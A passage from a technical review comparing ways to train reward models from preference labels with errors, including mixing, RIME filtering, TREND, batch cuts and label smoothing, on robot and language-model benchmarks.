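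The random labeller is a much fairer test. A quarter of the labels are random, and half of those are right by chance, so about 12.5% of all labels are wrong. The true figure may be somewhat higher because the simulated "reliable" labellers can also err on close pairs. To a method that ignores labeller identities, these errors look like random flips, at a rate close to that of *B-Pref*'s Mistake teacher. Mixing should dilute this kind of error best, but MCP still finished below RIME, which also works without identities.

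The written results group MCP with PEBBLE without ranking the two, so they don't show that mixing helped, though they don't rule out a modest gain. The study also has no runs with four reliable labellers, which would show how much of MCP's shortfall came from the errors and how much from the task itself. It tests MCP on three tasks and doesn't vary the label budget.

### More labels or better ones?

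Hosseini and colleagues did vary the budget on Walker, from 500 to 5,000 comparisons, with five labellers and five seeds per condition. They ran only TriTrust, so the results are evidence about the value of labels in general, not about MCP's feedback efficiency.

When at least four of the five labellers were reliable, the agent did fairly well with 500 comparisons and stopped improving much after 2,000 to 3,000. Extra labels could make up for random labellers. With two reliable and three random labellers, the agent scored only 263 at 500 comparisons but reached a high return by 3,000 to 5,000. Extra labels did not help as much when reversed labellers dominated, because each new batch repeated the same error.

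Replacing one of the three random labellers with a reversed one raised the score at 500 comparisons from 263 to 533. Across four such swaps, the average gain was 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, with no gain left by 3,000. The size of the gain is uncertain with five seeds per condition, but an improvement makes sense for a method that can invert a reversed labeller's answers. The same swap would hurt MCP, because a reversed labeller in a group of five makes 20% of all labels wrong, compared with 10% for a random one.

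TriTrust's performance depends on details that a reimplementation could easily miss. In a test on Walker with two reliable labellers, two random and one reversed, the full method held a return of about 950. Without the extra weight that suppresses low-trust labellers, it levelled off at about 550 because the random labellers kept influencing the reward. An older approach, which estimates how often each labeller reports the correct answer, reached about 850 and then fell to roughly 700 late in training.

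### Later work by the MCP authors

Heo, Kim and their four co-authors on MCP have since turned to the choice of pairs. Their *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (ICLR 2026) presents a method called PoLiCER. They argue that many selection rules waste labels on old experience, because the buffer still holds clips of behaviour that the agent has abandoned. PoLiCER favours segments that the current policy is likely to produce.

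If all the labels concern what the agent is doing now, the guidance becomes too local, the model overfits to early feedback, and the agent overestimates the value of its actions. PoLiCER therefore occasionally resets the reward model and the associated value network, using the value network's outputs to decide when. Heo and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods on locomotion and manipulation tasks.

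PoLiCER's abstract mentions neither mixing nor wrong labels. The two methods could work together, since PoLiCER decides which pairs to label and MCP decides how to train on them. They also overlap, because resetting a network and mixing its training data both counteract memorization. Running each method alone and then both together would show whether mixing still helps when the network is also reset.

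## Choosing between mixing, filtering and modelling the labellers

Mixing keeps all the labels and spreads out their influence, so it doesn't need to identify the false ones, estimate the error rate or record who labelled what. Other remedies need more information or more labels, and some of them have worked with 30% or 40% of the labels wrong. The choice depends mostly on how common the errors are and whether they follow a pattern, but also on who is labelling. If some people may be answering backwards and the program records who labelled each pair, a method that models the labellers, such as TriTrust, can use those answers. The remedies below work without that record.

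### Label smoothing

Smoothing is easy to use because it adds only one setting and the user needs to know nothing about the errors. In both robot tests below, it lowered the target for the chosen segment from 1 to 0.95 and raised the target for the other from 0 to 0.05. On Walker, with 500 labels and 10% of them wrong, Lee and colleagues found only "marginal" gains. At a 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues found that smoothing left PEBBLE slightly worse on three of four tasks. On the fourth, success rose from 22% to 28%, a gain well within the spread between runs.

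Some arithmetic suggests why. Random flips already soften the labels on average. If 30% of labels are wrong, the average target for the better segment is 0.7, and smoothing only moves it to 0.68. Smoothing also reduces the slope of the loss by the same amount for correct and false labels. For a pair with a reward gap of 2, the slope falls from 0.88 to 0.83 for a false label and from 0.12 to 0.07 for a correct one, so the ratio between them rises from about seven to about twelve.

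Smoothing does prevent overconfidence, because widening the reward gap beyond about 2.9 no longer lowers the loss. This can matter a lot in language models. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the 10% of a chat dataset with the clearest preferences. With ordinary labels, the training loss soon fell to zero and the model picked up superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the loss above zero and improved accuracy significantly.

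### Filtering by loss: RIME

RIME, by Cheng and colleagues, uses the loss to find false labels. For the pair with a reward gap of 2, a correct label has a loss of 0.13 and a false one has a loss of 2.13. They prove more generally that if no correct label has a loss above ρ, every false label has a loss of at least about −ln ρ + ρ/2, which is 2.1 for ρ = 0.13.

At each training step, RIME sorts the labels by loss:

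- It keeps a label whose loss is below a threshold. The threshold comes from the formula above, with ρ set to the largest loss among the labels RIME trusted at the last update. RIME adds a margin of three standard deviations of the losses at first, and later shrinks it to one.
- It reverses a label whose loss is above 6.9, which means the model gives the labelled winner less than one chance in a thousand.
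- It leaves out the rest.

An untrained reward model gives every pair a loss near 0.69, whatever the label, so the filter cannot at first distinguish faulty labels from correct ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the novelty reward. This "warm start" also reduces the drop in performance when the agent switches to learned rewards.

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with several simpler changes to PEBBLE at a 30% error rate. The first two columns show returns, and the last two show success rates in percent.

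| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28 | 4 |
| Absolute-error loss | 453 | 246 | 71 | 18 |
| Dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74 | 38 |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80 | 59 |

RIME came first on every task, but its leads over simple dropping on Quadruped and Button Press are tiny compared with the spread between runs. It helped the dropping rule that it could discard up to 30% of the labels, exactly the true error rate. The absolute-error loss is worth trying because it takes as little compute as smoothing. It replaces the cross-entropy with the distance between prediction and label, so a correct and a false label on the same pair have equal influence, and the false label loses the sevenfold advantage it had under cross-entropy.

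RIME can be used without knowing the error rate. It has several settings, and Cheng and colleagues list the extra tuning as a limitation, although the only setting they changed between the two benchmarks was how fast the margin shrinks. The larger drawback is that it needs many labels. With 30% of them wrong, RIME's success rate on Button Press was 39% with 10,000 labels and 80% with 20,000. The comparison on Hammer used 80,000.

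How much RIME's warm start matters depends on the label budget. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, filtering and flipping scored 457 without the warm start and 741 with it. On Button Press, with 20,000 labels, they reached 65% without it and 80% with it. A filter seems to need either plenty of labels or a good starting point. Mixing doesn't have this problem, which is an argument for it when labels are very scarce, but RIME did better in the one comparison that included both methods.

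Trying to get more out of each label can hurt performance when labels are unreliable. On Walker, SURF, which trains on its own confident predictions, averaged 211 over five error rates up to 30%, while plain PEBBLE averaged 692. Anyone who combines mixing with pseudo-labels should check that the pseudo-labels still help at the expected error rate.

### Three reward models and a few demonstrations: TREND

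A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. If it has learned a false pattern, the labels that fit the pattern have low losses and pass the filter. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models that select data for one another. In each batch, the first model selects the 60% of pairs with the lowest losses for the second to train on. The second does the same for the third, and the third for the first. The models start from different random weights and train on the data in different orders, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

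On Hammer with 40% of labels wrong, this exchange raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. When each model trained on its own low-loss pairs instead, the agent did worse, but still better than PEBBLE.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations per task. The agent first learns to imitate them, in place of PEBBLE's exploration phase, and continues some imitation during later training. With 40% of labels wrong, its success rate exceeded 80% on Button Press, Drawer Open and Hammer. In a test on Button Press, PEBBLE failed completely, the exchange without demonstrations reached about 40%, and adding a single demonstration raised that to about 90%. TREND also beat versions of PEBBLE and RIME that received the same demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone don't explain its results.

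The extra computation is modest, since PEBBLE already trains three reward models. The demonstrations may be a bigger obstacle, because someone has to be able to perform the task, and people often use comparisons when they can't. For example, a person can recognize a good backflip by a one-legged robot without being able to steer the robot through one.

TREND also needs a rough estimate of the error rate, because the share of pairs it keeps should ideally match the share of correct labels. The default of 60% matches a 40% error rate, but results on Hammer changed little for nearby values. At a 10% error rate, the default would discard at least a third of the correct labels.

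### Cautious batch cuts

Xie and colleagues avoid judging individual labels. Their method starts with every reward function the network can represent, collects labels in batches of ten, and removes the functions that disagree with too many labels in a batch. If the user sets a ceiling of 20% false labels, a function has to agree with at least eight out of ten to remain. If one disagreement were enough to remove a function, a single false label could permanently remove the true reward. With the batch rule, the true reward is certain to remain as long as no batch exceeds the ceiling.

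The table shows returns on Walker-Walk, averaged over five runs. Planning with the true reward scored 473.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE-style baseline | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| Batch cuts | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |

As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%, the baseline lost 38% of its return and the batch method lost 9%. Most of the difference appeared only at the highest error rate. On Cartpole-Swingup, where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the baseline's return had already fallen from 143 to 52 at 20%, while the batch method's had fallen only from 138 to 131.

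As in two of the RoDiF tests, the ceiling equalled the true error rate. A real user would have to guess that rate, and guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. With 20% of labels wrong on Walker, a ceiling of 30% made little difference, while a ceiling of zero caused a large drop. Chance variation is another reason to set the ceiling above the true error rate, since a labeller who errs at random 20% of the time will make more than two mistakes in about a third of batches of ten. But a higher ceiling removes fewer functions per batch, so the method probably needs more labels.

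The method also plans actions by trying out many possibilities in a simulator instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning, so its Walker scores can't be compared with RIME's.

### Errors that depend on what the clips show

Filters work when false labels are easy to distinguish from correct ones. Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that are harder to detect. In one pattern, they ranked pairs by how similar the two clips were and how uncertain the reward model's prediction was, then flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs. With 40% of labels wrong on HalfCheetah, RIME's return was 309 for random flips and 0.04 for this pattern. On Quadruped, an error rate of only 10% lowered its return from 575 to 326.

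On HalfCheetah, most of the harm came from flipping labels where the model was uncertain. Flipping by uncertainty alone left a return of 2, while flipping by similarity alone left 270. When the model gives both segments a probability of one half, a correct label and a false one have the same loss, 0.69, so the filter can't separate them. The model then learns the wrong order for the pairs it had not yet learned. Similar segments usually have similar true rewards, so mislabelling them does less harm.

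RIME failed to come first in 94% of conditions on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If the four methods compared were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of conditions, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. On Cheetah, it had no advantage over PEBBLE even in Cheng and colleagues' own tests with random flips.

Averaging should also struggle with these errors, because similar pairs tend to share them. But unlike a filter, mixing doesn't discard correct labels that contradict a false pattern. Li and colleagues' main experiments don't include mixing, so it's unclear which effect is larger.

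For errors like these, changing how people label may help more than changing the training method. Labellers who can skip a pair or call it a tie don't have to guess, and *B-Pref*'s results suggest that such answers do no harm. A clearer camera angle can fix a mistake that every labeller makes. Collecting a second label for a sample of pairs and checking where the two disagree also helps. But if everyone overlooks the same detail, they will agree on the wrong answer, so an expert should check some pairs too.

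### When people and the task reward disagree

Studies with human labels often measure error as disagreement with the task's reward function. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of human labels for Adroit Pen, a task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. They found that 60% of the labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the reward, and they call the labels "exceptionally noisy".

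Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the higher figure. Someone who picks at random disagrees with the reward half the time, so random mistakes can't push the expected rate above 50%. Chance could account for some of the excess in a small sample. With 100 labels, for example, 60% is two standard errors above 50%. Otherwise, the disagreement must be systematic. The labellers may have cared about smooth movement or the pen's final position, while the reward added up something else at every step. They may also have consistently misread the clips, or someone may have stored the labels in the wrong order.

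The agents' scores don't settle the matter. Yang and colleagues' method reached returns of 70 on the first set and 89 on the second, which seems far too high for labels that are mostly wrong. But on the Pen tasks the method also trained the agent to imitate the recorded behaviour, so the labels may have contributed little to the score. Yang and colleagues also flipped labels at random on Quadruped and found that performance fell as the rate approached 50%. This confirms that random labels are harmful, but it can't show whether the human labels were random.

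A better test would show the same pairs to the same people twice, and to other people. If the answers keep changing, the labels are noisy. If the answers are stable and still contradict the reward, the labellers are applying a different standard, and the reward may need correcting. In that case, a filter that works well will keep the majority's labels and remove those that agree with the reward, and mixing will also learn the majority's order. Either result is right if the labellers' standard is the one that counts, and wrong if they misunderstood the task.

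The Hopper experiment is more encouraging. RIME learned consecutive backflips from the students' labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, even though the students often disagreed with the experts' reward. People judge the backflips by watching them, so this success doesn't depend on treating the experts' reward as the truth.

### Language-model preferences

Reward models for language models learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped, and that at 30% the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

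Those percentages overstate how well the models perform, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would score 55% if it retained 79% of that accuracy, only five points better than guessing. At the top of the range, it would still score about 67%.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the reward gaps. As the error rate rose, the models' probabilities moved towards one half. This shift lowers the loss, because when 30% of labels are wrong, the best gap for a clear preference is only about 0.85. Reinforcement learning usually penalises a language model for drifting from its original behaviour, so smaller reward gaps have less influence on what it learns. Shen and colleagues measured the reward models' accuracy and confidence but didn't train language models with them.

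Robot reward models may be less tolerant of faulty comparisons than language reward models, for several reasons. The language datasets contain at least 30,000 pairs, while a Walker experiment may use 500. Language reward models also start from networks that have already learned a lot about text. Finally, the language datasets are fixed, so a bad reward can't lead to worse comparisons later unless the developers collect new labels as the model improves.

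Human errors in these datasets are probably not uniform either, and are likely to cluster on pairs of replies that are almost equally good. Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. If two labellers err independently and equally often, these rates imply that each is wrong about 25% of the time at Anthropic and 16% at OpenAI.

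To find doubtful labels, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged the score gap (chosen reply minus rejected reply) for each pair. In about a quarter of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset, the rejected reply scored higher on average. They also compared the labels in a validation set with GPT-4's judgments. Agreement was 96% for the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54% for pairs with gaps near zero, and 16% for the 500 with the most negative gaps.

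This ranking lets the remedy vary from pair to pair. Reward models trained only on the bottom 20% of pairs did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels made them useful. For pairs near zero, where either reply could reasonably be preferred, Wang and colleagues recommend smoothing the labels. For clear preferences, they add a margin to the loss to push the two scores further apart. The method works without a known error rate, but someone has to choose the cutoffs between these groups, and training ten large reward models is expensive. It also shares RIME's weakness, because all ten models can learn the same false pattern from the same data.

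Neither study provides evidence about mixup on language preferences. Shen and colleagues measure the effect of noise without trying to reduce it, and Wang and colleagues propose flipping, smoothing and margins for doubtful labels. The robot results don't provide that evidence either, because words can't be averaged like joint angles and two replies rarely have the same length.

One could instead average the network's internal representations. These reward models usually compute the score with a single linear layer at the end, so mixing just before that layer would give exactly the weighted average of the two original score gaps, as in the linear example for robots. This would avoid impossible inputs, but in image experiments mixing in late layers brought little or no benefit. The program would also have to shuffle the order of the replies, because these datasets usually store the chosen reply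 first.
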